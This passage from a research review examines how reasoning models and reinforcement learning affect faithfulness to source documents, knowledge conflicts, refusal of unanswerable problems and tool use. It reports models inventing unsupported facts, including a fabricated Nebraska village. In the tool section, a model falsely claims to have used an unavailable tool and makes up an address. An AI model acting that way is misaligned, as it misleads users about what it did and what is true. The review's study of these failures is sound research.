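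Tamber and colleagues found that AlignScore was also close to chance on the hard cases of *FaithBench*, so its averages are a poor basis for ranking these models. The SummaC averages come from the same tables and should be read with some caution too. GPT-5's SummaC average is only 0.4 points above plain GPT-4.1's, which is best read as a tie.

### Human ratings and a judge model

Yuan and Zhang also had two PhD students rate summaries from five of the set-ups on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with those of G-Eval, a GPT-based judge model.

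| Set-up | Faithfulness, people | Completeness, people | Conciseness, people | Faithfulness, G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4.1, best of three | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.97 |
| GPT-4.1, summarize in parts | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| GPT-4.1, extract, then summarize | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 | 4.99 |

G-Eval gave nearly everything full marks for faithfulness. Its averages span only 0.03 points, compared with 0.44 for the students' ratings. It ranked extract-then-summarize slightly above GPT-5, while the students ranked extract-then-summarize last. The students rated only summaries from arXiv, SciGen and WikiHow, but the different mix of documents doesn't explain the disagreement. On those three datasets alone, G-Eval's averages are 4.97 for GPT-5 and 4.99 for extract-then-summarize. A judge model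 this lenient would miss even a large difference between reasoning and ordinary models.

The human ratings are the study's best evidence that GPT-5 is at least as faithful as GPT-4.1, but they are still weak evidence. GPT-5 scores 0.20 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, but on WikiHow it scores lower, at 4.45 compared with 4.60. Yuan and Zhang don't report how many summaries the students rated or how closely their ratings agreed.

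The students' ratings offer less support for the claim that prompted reasoning weakens faithfulness, because only one of the three strategies they rated, extract-then-summarize, scored below the plain prompt.

One of the WikiHow guides, on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, recommends pieces of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. GPT-5 and plain GPT-4.1 both kept this distinction. When GPT-4.1 summarized in parts, it applied the 2 to 3 inch length to all sticks, probably because the merging step had dropped the condition. It also wrote that a consistent size ensures "even cooking and presentation", a reason the guide doesn't give. This addition by an ordinary model is benign, since any cook would accept the reason. The extract-then-summarize version left out the final cutting step.

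Under the students' guidelines, a summary gets a 3 if it has some inaccuracies or includes inferred details that the source doesn't explicitly support. The even-cooking remark and a wrong measurement could therefore lower a summary's rating by the same amount, and an average rating doesn't distinguish between them. GPT-5's 4.42 could reflect a few harmful errors or a larger number of harmless additions.

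### Staying close to the source's wording

Abstractiveness complicates any comparison based on automatic scores. Suppose an article reports that a candidate won 70% of the vote. A detector can easily match a summary that repeats "won 70% of the vote" with the source. "Won comfortably" is a fair paraphrase, but matching it requires inferring that 70% counts as comfortable, so the detector may give it a lower score. A model that copies more will therefore tend to score as more faithful than one that paraphrases, even if a careful reader would find no errors in either model's summaries.

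Yuan and Zhang found that more abstractive set-ups tended to have lower SummaC scores. Their averages give a correlation of about −0.5 across all twelve set-ups. GPT-5 is the only reasoning model that fits their description of the reasoning models as relatively extractive, meaning that they stay close to the source's wording. Its abstractiveness is 59.5, the lowest of the twelve, compared with 61.3 for plain GPT-4.1, 63.0 for o1 and 65.5 for o3. GPT-5's narrow lead on the detectors could therefore come from copying more, and the lower scores of o1 and o3 from copying less.

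Correcting for abstractiveness would not be straightforward, because unsupported additions also raise it. For example, R1 described "Weekly Idol" as a South Korean television show, using words that were missing from the passage because the passage did not contain that fact. A correction that treated all new wording as harmless paraphrase would remove part of the effect being studied. To separate paraphrases from unsupported additions, someone has to check whether the passage supports the new wording.

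GPT-5 also wrote longer summaries, averaging 36% of the source's length compared with 29% for plain GPT-4.1. Longer summaries have more room for errors, so its faithfulness scores are somewhat more impressive than they look. The length probably also explains why the students found its summaries the most complete and least concise.

### Dialogues and medical reports

In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) viewed reasoning models less favorably. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four sets of dialogues: text messages, everyday conversations, Chinese customer-service chats and long meetings.

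One of their measures, novelty, is the share of words in a summary that do not appear in the dialogue. The reasoning model scored higher in all twelve comparisons (three pairs of models on four datasets). The gap was small for text messages (0.70 for R1 and 0.66 for V3) and larger for meetings (0.59 and 0.45). R1's meeting summaries were slightly shorter than V3's, so length doesn't explain their higher novelty. GPT-5's closeness to the source is thus an exception among the reasoning models in these two studies.

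Jin and colleagues then had judge models rank the six models' summaries of 100 text-message dialogues. One criterion was consistency, which covers factual errors and unsupported details. V3 ranked above R1 and Qwen2.5 above QwQ, while o1 and GPT-4o were about level. This resembles Vectara's finding for R1, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. The judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, the three ordinary models whose own summaries were being ranked. They also ranked the summaries by how well they matched a human-written reference, so including a supported detail that the reference left out could lower a summary's rank.

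A case study from Jin and colleagues shows how hard the labels are to get right. In the dialogue, Oli tells his friends about a car accident on Circle Drive and says that he tried to get to the Circle Mall. R1 mentions this attempt in its chain of thought, and Jin and colleagues highlight it as a possible hallucination, although Oli did say it. Nobody in the dialogue says that the accident was near the mall, but R1's summary and the human-written reference both include this inference, while V3's summary does not. Under a strict definition, both R1 and the human made an unsupported addition.

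Jin and colleagues also had V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 score R1's chains of thought for the same 100 dialogues. Most of the chains scored well on logic and on sticking to the dialogue, but the quality of the reasoning correlated only weakly with the quality of the summary. This is consistent with Vectara's transplant test, in which V3's summaries did not become less faithful when it was given R1's reasoning text.

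Medical summaries matter more to their readers, but the available results don't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between models. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) has this limitation.

In the radiology evaluation, models rewrote altered reports for patients. When the radiologist's concluding impression was removed, GPT-5-mini scored about 0.95 out of 1 for factual faithfulness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.90 and MedGemma, a medical model, about 0.85. When terms were substituted, GPT-5-mini scored about 0.86, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 scored below 0.50. These models differ in size, developer and medical training, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

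*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a claim as hallucinated if the input doesn't support it or if it is medically false, so its definition doesn't distinguish faithfulness from factuality.

### More or less thinking in one model

A gap between different models can have many explanations, so Yuan and Zhang also varied how much a single model reasons, running GPT-5 at settings from minimal to high effort on WikiHow, arXiv and SciGen. As effort rose, AlignScore fell clearly and SummaC fell slightly, while similarity to the reference summaries stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the model "over-thinks" the source instead of compressing it faithfully.

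Their test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results. They set its thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens it may use for reasoning, to 0, 256 or 1,024.

| Dataset and detector | Budget 0 | Budget 256 | Budget 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, AlignScore | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| CNN/DM, SummaC | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| arXiv, AlignScore | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| arXiv, SummaC | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
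| SciGen, AlignScore | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SciGen, SummaC | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

On the arXiv papers, raising the thinking budget from 256 to 1,024 lowered AlignScore by 0.23, a large drop, and raised SummaC by 0.06. The two detectors scored the same summaries, so at least one of them is wrong about whether the extra thinking made the summaries more or less faithful. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 documents, and nobody checked these summaries by hand.

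Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard provides a direct counterexample to the GPT-5 result. It gives GPT-5 a hallucination rate of 4.9% at minimal effort and 1.4% at high effort, or about 41 flagged summaries against 12. That difference is too large to be chance, although the high-effort summaries were longer (96 words against 84). For o4-mini, the rates were 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high effort.

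The conflict may come partly from the documents, since Vectara used short passages, mostly news, while Yuan and Zhang used guides, papers and tables. They also used different detectors, and HHEM misses many subtle errors. Vectara later replaced this leaderboard, partly because the best models' scores had become so similar. On the FaithJudge board, two of the Claude models did equally well with thinking on and off. Across the Claude results on that board and the results above, there is no consistent sign that thinking longer makes summaries less faithful.

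Results on other tasks suggest that the effect depends on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models with questions about controlled worlds whose true state is known. With thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the context carefully, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect, which required it to work out what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. If this carries over to summaries, thinking would help a model report what a document states but also make it more likely to add what the document only suggests, such as the accident being near the mall.

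The effect of reasoning also varies in direction when models answer from memory. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more thinking increased hallucination in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, and reduced it in Grok-3 mini and a model distilled from R1. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that the share of GPT-5.5's references that could be verified rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort. These tests measure factuality, so they don't predict how faithful the same models are to a source document.

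### What switching thinking off leaves in place

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the thinking and non-thinking modes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the thinking at the time of use. As with the Claude models, the comparison can't measure how training changed the weights.

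Suppose a model makes unsupported additions in 3% of its summaries before reasoning training. After the training, it makes them in 8% with thinking off and 6% with thinking on. An on/off test would correctly show that thinking reduces additions by two percentage points. But it would not show that the training had doubled the rate, from 3% to 6%, for someone who uses the model with thinking on.

The non-thinking mode is also a product of training, so it differs from the model that existed before reasoning training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Alibaba fine-tuned the flagship Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. The smaller models learned both modes from the flagship ones. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

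Comparing a reasoning model with thinking off to an older ordinary model comes a little closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. Vectara measured a hallucination rate of 2.8% for Qwen3-32B with thinking off, almost the same as the 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. GPT-5 at minimal effort hallucinated more often than GPT-4.1, at 4.9% against 2.0%. However, neither pair shares a base model, so differences in pretraining could hide an effect of reasoning training or look like one.

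## Documents that contradict what the model already believes

A model that answers questions from retrieved passages can replace what the source states with something it learned in training, rather than just adding to the source. Summaries rarely reveal this kind of unfaithfulness. Researchers call a disagreement between a document and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives the example of a passage that falsely states that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. If a user supplies this passage and asks where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, the faithful answer is Oslo, even though it is false. A model that names the Saltfjellet mountains, much further north, is right about the world but unfaithful to the passage.

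People often use retrieval because their documents are newer or more specialized than the model's training data, so when the two conflict, the model's remembered answer is likely to be the wrong one. Ordinary question-answering tests can't show whether a model ignored the document, because when the document and the model's memory agree, a correct answer could have come from either. Researchers therefore change the document and check whether the answer changes with it.

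A model can also fail such a test by misreading the passage. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *FaithfulRAG* that an ordinary retrieval set-up gave the remembered answer in 13.6% of cases on one dataset and 16.4% on another, and misread the passage in 5.2% and 7.1%. Prompts that favored the passage cut the errors from memory to about 9% on both datasets, but misreadings rose to 6.4% and 14.1%.

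### R1 and V3 with true, false and irrelevant passages

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compares DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a standard dataset. Each model received either a correct passage from the dataset or a false or irrelevant one written by GPT-4o mini.

| Passage | What the score counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Responses containing the correct answer | 69% | 70% |
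| False | Responses containing the passage's false answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Responses such as "I don't know" | 93% | 94% |

The models never differ by more than one question in a hundred, so R1's higher hallucination rate in summaries does not show up here. But the test is too small to rule out a moderate gap, because the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 78% is about 11 points. The scoring also doesn't penalize additions, so R1 could "overhelp" as much as it does in summaries without lowering its score. For example, a response that answers Oslo and then adds three unsupported facts about Norway gets full credit.

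R1's chain of thought for the Oslo passage discusses the conflict at length, giving Oslo's latitude as about 59°55′ N and the Arctic Circle's as about 66°33′ N. It suggests that the passage may contain an error and names Saltfjellet, but then chooses Oslo because the question is based on the passage. The final answer is only "Oslo", with no warning. Such conflicts added little to the length of R1's responses, which averaged 219 tokens with false passages and 199 with correct ones. Irrelevant passages raised the average to 1,311.

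Newer models also leave many conflicts unmentioned. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably supply from memory. In the multiple-choice part, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation for the user, while Claude did the opposite.

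Most users would probably want the model to point out the conflict, but doing so makes faithfulness harder to measure. An answer like "the passage says Oslo, but the Arctic Circle is much further north" reports the source correctly and warns the reader. A strict detector would still flag the second half, because the passage doesn't support it.

A second experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used mislabeled examples instead of a passage. R1 received 32 sentences labeled positive or negative, with no explanation of the task, and had to label a new one. The researchers gradually increased the share of wrong labels in the examples.

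| Wrong labels among the examples | R1's accuracy by the true labels | Average chain of thought, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| All | 6% | 1,184 |

R1 evidently follows the examples even when they contradict the ordinary meaning of the words. Its chains of thought were longest when most labels were wrong but a few were right, which leaves no simple rule to find. One of these chains included the guess that the label depended on whether a sentence had an even number of e's. The results cover only R1, so they can't show whether V3 is more or less likely to follow bad examples.

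### How much the instruction decides

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on 200 factual questions, half of them about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible but false answer. The models faced every question under three instructions:

- Answer only from the document.
- Answer from your own knowledge, because the document may contain errors.
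- Reconsider an earlier answer. The conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then reported a source that disagreed.

Under the document-only instruction, the models followed the document in 95% to 99% of cases and never gave the remembered answer instead. The study doesn't list separate rates for the other two instructions, but we can estimate their combined rate from its totals. The models followed the document 2,263 times overall, and about 1,565 of those must have been under the document-only instruction. That leaves about 700 of the 3,200 responses under the other two, or 22%.

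*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a companion study by the same researcher, gives rates for five models and adds a version with no instruction, in which the false sentence precedes the question.

| Followed the false document | Document only | No instruction | After giving its own answer | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
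| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The first and last columns use the same 100 questions and false sentences and differ only in the instruction. In one case, the document credits David Nutter with an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude names Nutter when told to use only the document and Trikonis when told to use its own knowledge. The own-knowledge rates probably exclude responses that gave neither answer, since the study's breakdown by fame implies lower figures, such as 63% for DeepSeek-V3.

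Once a model has committed to an answer, the subject's fame affects whether the model switches to the document's answer. Llama switched for 85% of the obscure subjects but only 54% of the famous ones.

The two studies differ on how often a model abandons its earlier answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time in the companion study, but the totals in the eight-model study imply a rate of at most about half. The eight-model study asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which may have led the model to recall more of what it had learned. The scoring also differed. The companion study searched each response for the false answer, so it could have counted a response that mentioned the answer only to reject it.

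Changing a prompt's wording can shift a model's reliance on its document by 90 points. Benchmarks whose prompts forbid outside knowledge, such as Vectara's and FaithJudge, therefore test models under the instruction that most suppresses their use of memory.

### Native and prompted reasoning

Three of the eight models reason natively: R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on. Jeripity Venkata also ran Gemini and Claude with thinking off, so the two settings can be compared within the same model family.

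| Model | Followed the document, out of about 600 responses | Gave neither answer, obscure subjects | Claimed to know the false answer independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking off | 284 | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude, thinking on | 262 | 48% | 4.2% |
| Gemini, thinking off | 286 | 51% | 5.6% |
| Gemini, thinking on | 298 | 50% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 259 | 40% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 251 | 43% | 3.6% |

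The middle column covers only cases in which the model had already given an answer. The last column is a share of the responses that followed the document. It is an upper limit because about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms.

With thinking on, Claude followed the document a little less often and Gemini a little more often, but chance could explain both changes. R1 and V3 also followed it about equally often. The outlier is Llama 4 Maverick, an ordinary model, which followed the document 363 times. In up to 15.2% of those cases it also claimed independent knowledge of the false answer, so a model can follow a document and still add unsupported claims. For example, when a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama invented a Nebraska village of that name to support it.

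The models still wrote out their reasoning on request when thinking was off, so the control compares two ways of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Like any comparison of thinking on and off, it also can't isolate the effect of training.

So neither this study nor *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* shows an effect of reinforcement learning. The large differences come from the instruction and the model family. The similar results for R1 and V3 are evidence against a large effect on how much models rely on documents, but other differences in their training could have masked one.

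### One model before and after training

A cleaner test gives the same model the same contradicting documents before and after training. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, did this with GRPO, although they trained on questions about documents, not on mathematics. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and rewarded it according to how well its answers matched the correct ones. They then tested it on 1,089 facts it could recall from memory, each paired with a text that contradicted the fact.

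Among answers that matched either the text or the remembered fact, 55.8% followed the text before training and 56.9% did after. Across four training runs, the average gain was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.2. The score that the training rewarded rose much more, from 0.442 to 0.563. The result was similar for a model with 3 billion parameters, whose share of answers following the text fell by an average of 0.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning on contradicting documents had a larger effect on the smaller model, raising that share to 62.0%.

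Outcome-only rewards thus left these models' reliance on documents almost unchanged. One likely reason is that all the sampled answers earned the same reward on about 61% of the training questions, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal. The runs also lasted only 200 steps, and training a larger model for longer could give a different result.

Evidence from public models is less direct. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) followed Llama and OLMo models through successive training stages. RLVR mostly preserved the models' existing preferences for certain kinds of document, such as fluent ones, but the study doesn't isolate RLVR's effect on how often the models follow a document.

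In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, the "Think" version of OLMo-3-7B lost 8.1 points and the "Instruct" version lost 7.8. The models they tested rarely fell back on the real-world answer. The two versions did differ on reasoning questions that couldn't be answered from the passage, where the correct response was to decline. With invented names, Think's score fell by 5.5 points and Instruct's rose by 4.2. These are separate finished models, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

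The clearest harm comes from a different kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher guides it token by token. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this and other methods. They also edited scientific papers so that one changed fact supported a different answer.

| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Kept the old answer after the edit |
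|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Imitating answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Imitating reasoning that ends in a correct answer | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper. The more a method improved accuracy on the original papers, the more it harmed performance on the edited ones. A developer who tested only the originals would miss this harm. On-policy distillation increased kept answers by about 20 points where the untrained model already strongly favored the original answer without seeing the paper, and by about 5 points where it favored that answer least.

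None of these methods is reinforcement learning, but imitating reasoning that ends in a correct answer resembles a large part of R1's fine-tuning. The damage can be avoided. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the decisive passage during on-policy distillation, the student kept the old answer 14.8% of the time, less often than before training.

An experiment with puzzles suggests when reinforcement learning might do similar damage. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock has probably changed and the player should try a hammer. For a lock that rarely changes, reinforcement learning improved play by cutting the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10% and raising it after two failures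 from 56% to 77%.

But when the original model almost never tried the hammer at the right moment, training had no successes to reward, so it kept rewarding the key. The hammer's small probability fell by a further quarter to a half. The puzzles can't establish whether the same holds for documents. If it does, reinforcement learning would strengthen reliance on memory mainly in models that already seldom follow a contradicting document. The five models in the companion study followed such a document at least 85% of the time when they had no instruction.

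## What reinforcement learning on mathematics does to other tasks

The most direct test of whether RLVR erodes faithfulness would be to compare a model's summaries of the same documents before and after training it on mathematics alone. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have made such before-and-after comparisons on other tasks, measuring whether models still refuse unanswerable questions, whether they invent tools they don't have, and how well they recall facts. All three are related to unsupported additions, but none involves writing a summary.

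### Refusing unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The training algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and the reward depended on whether the problem had one:

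| Problem | Correct answer | Any other answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 1 |

In standard training, every problem is answerable, so only the top row applies and refusing never earns a reward. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by saying it doesn't know. The reward therefore directly discourages refusal, but it neither encourages nor discourages stray remarks.

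All four models refused less often after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The models did not refuse often even before training, when their average refusal rates over three sets of unanswerable questions ranged from 0% to about 20%.

In the original version of one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Shi and colleagues removed the information that the numbers start with 1.

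The model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers, from a to a + 17, which isn't given in the problem. Their sum is 18a + 153. If the erased number is a + m, the other 17 add up to 17a + 153 − m. Their average is 602/17, so their sum must be 602, which gives m = 17a − 449. Since m must be between 0 and 17, a must be 27 and m must be 10, and the model answered 37.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends entirely on the invented premise. The remaining numbers have a whole-number sum, so their count must be a multiple of 17, and four sets of numbers fit:

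| Numbers on the blackboard | How many | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |

The original problem's answer is 7. A version of the model also trained on unanswerable problems correctly answered "I don't know" to the altered problem, but its reasoning stated that infinitely many combinations were possible, when there are only four. A reward based only on the final answer would still have given this refusal the full reward.

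To produce this second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering the originals, for example by deleting a condition or making one ambiguous. The table gives refusal rates after training without and with these unanswerable problems. SelfAware consists of factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located, and SUM is Shi and colleagues' own set of altered mathematics problems.

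| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% and 81% | 1% and 94% | 1% and 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% and 85% | 9% and 99% | 2% and 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% and 79% | 1% and 70% | 0% and 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% and 4% | 16% and 35% | 0% and 1% |

For the three larger models, a small change in the training data reversed the loss of refusal, even on factual questions that the training had not included. The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse. The loss more likely came from training data that never rewarded a refusal than from learning to reason, since such a small change probably would not have reversed an inherent effect of reasoning training.

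Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The 94% on SelfAware can't establish this, because the study included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

The reward also gives a model an incentive to refuse too often. If the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.1 on average, and answering earns 0.9 times its chance of being right. Refusing earns more whenever that chance is below about 11%, so the model could learn to refuse problems that look difficult. Errors in the altered problems would add to this. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

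The effect on answerable problems was small but mostly negative. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on grade-school problems and from 55% to 47% on a harder competition, although the competition has only 40 problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, its average accuracy fell by about ten points.

Only an exact "I don't know" in a box counted as a refusal. A model that pointed out the missing condition in its own words would have counted as failing to refuse, so part of the measured drop could come from a change in wording.

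*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having a judge model count any expression of uncertainty, or any remark that a question can't be answered, as declining. It compared the published versions of the open model Tulu 3 from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on people's preferences mostly made the model better at declining unanswerable questions. The RLVR stage, which used mathematics and checkable instructions, made it worse at this. Because each version was trained from the one before, this is good evidence that RLVR itself makes a model less likely to decline.

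A more widely quoted result from Kirichenko and colleagues is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from two models trained to reason by imitation, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. Both models often gave a definite answer after a chain of thought that expressed doubt.

The results apply more directly to questions about a document that doesn't contain the answer than to summaries. A model that invents a starting number for a blackboard problem might also invent a year for an election when it summarizes the Goldsmith article, but only the problem requires the missing detail. On questions that the document doesn't answer, Tighidet and colleagues found a similar difference between the "Think" and "Instruct" versions of OLMo, but they couldn't attribute it to reinforcement learning.

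### Inventing tools

Language models can use tools, such as a program that looks up restaurant addresses, by writing instructions that other software carries out. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the tool they need is missing. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. In one task the model has no tools, and in the other it has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

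In one example, a user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant and named the tool to use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with no tools available, claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1, the judge, counted this as a hallucination. A response counted as correct if it explained that the tool was unavailable or told the user how to find the information elsewhere.

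In the first of four experiments, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that require tools, and the rate of invented or misused tools rose steeply. The model could just have learned to call tools whenever possible, so they trained the same model on GSM8K instead, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The rate still rose on both test tasks as training continued.

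Yin and colleagues give the least detail about the mathematics run, which is the most relevant to RLVR. They show its rates only as a graph, for one model and one dataset.

The third experiment compared finished models, and the fourth removed the chain of thought from the training on tool tasks. The table shows the hallucination rates for both experiments and for the original training on tool tasks.

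| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training on tool tasks with thinking | 34.8% and 90.2% | 54.7% and 100% |
| The same model, before and after training on tool tasks without thinking | 34.8% and 41.4% | 54.7% and 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1 | 34.8% and 74.3% | 54.7% and 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% and 5.4% | 36.2% and 56.8% |
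| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% and 8.8% | 46.6% and 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% and 17.6% | 33.8% and 42.6% |

The rate rises in every row, but some rows are weak evidence. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the increase is from 12 responses to 16, which could be chance. DeepSeek built the distilled model on a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 rather than on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it may never have had the same training in following instructions or using tools. In the task with an irrelevant tool, reasoning models received a system prompt to think and then call functions, while ordinary models received one only to call functions. The task without tools used the same neutral prompt for both, so it is the fairer comparison.

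Yin and colleagues conclude from the fourth experiment that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, rather than with reinforcement learning in general. Their two training runs used the same data, reward and settings, and differed only in whether the model had to think before acting. Reinforcement learning without a chain of thought had a much smaller effect.

But the model that thought before acting also learned much more. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's rose only to 0.28. If models invent more tools as they learn more, thinking could matter mainly because it makes training more effective. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the thinking model every 100 steps, so they could have compared the two models when both scored 0.28.

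The experiment also didn't test the original model prompted to think before acting. In the task without tools, the original model without thinking invented tools 34.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the model trained without thinking and 90.2% for the model trained with thinking. If the original model had also invented tools about 90% of the time when prompted to think, thinking alone would explain the increase. If it had stayed near 35%, the increase would require both thinking and reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 results suggest that thinking by itself has a modest effect, but they come from different models with different training.

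Both runs used tool tasks, so they can't show which part of the mathematics training caused its effect. Yin and colleagues did rule out one other explanation for the tool-trained model's results, that it had become worse at following instructions generally. Its score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and it became better at using the tools it did have.

Instructing this model not to use tools that the prompt does not provide reduced its hallucination rate without tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Instructions had a much larger effect in the tests with contradicting documents. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses reduced the hallucination rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

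An invented address is an unsupported claim, so this experiment is somewhat closer to unfaithful summarizing than a wrong answer in mathematics is. But the model has no source to stay close to, and the user has asked for something it can't provide. Inventing a restaurant address is also never benign, whereas R1's additions to summaries were mostly true details that nobody had asked for.

### Recalling facts without documents

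*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, to compare published models that had received different kinds of training. TriviaQA comes with passages that contain the answers, but Yao and colleagues left these out so that the models had to answer from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the pairs.

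| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 and 28.5 | 76.8 and 79.0 |
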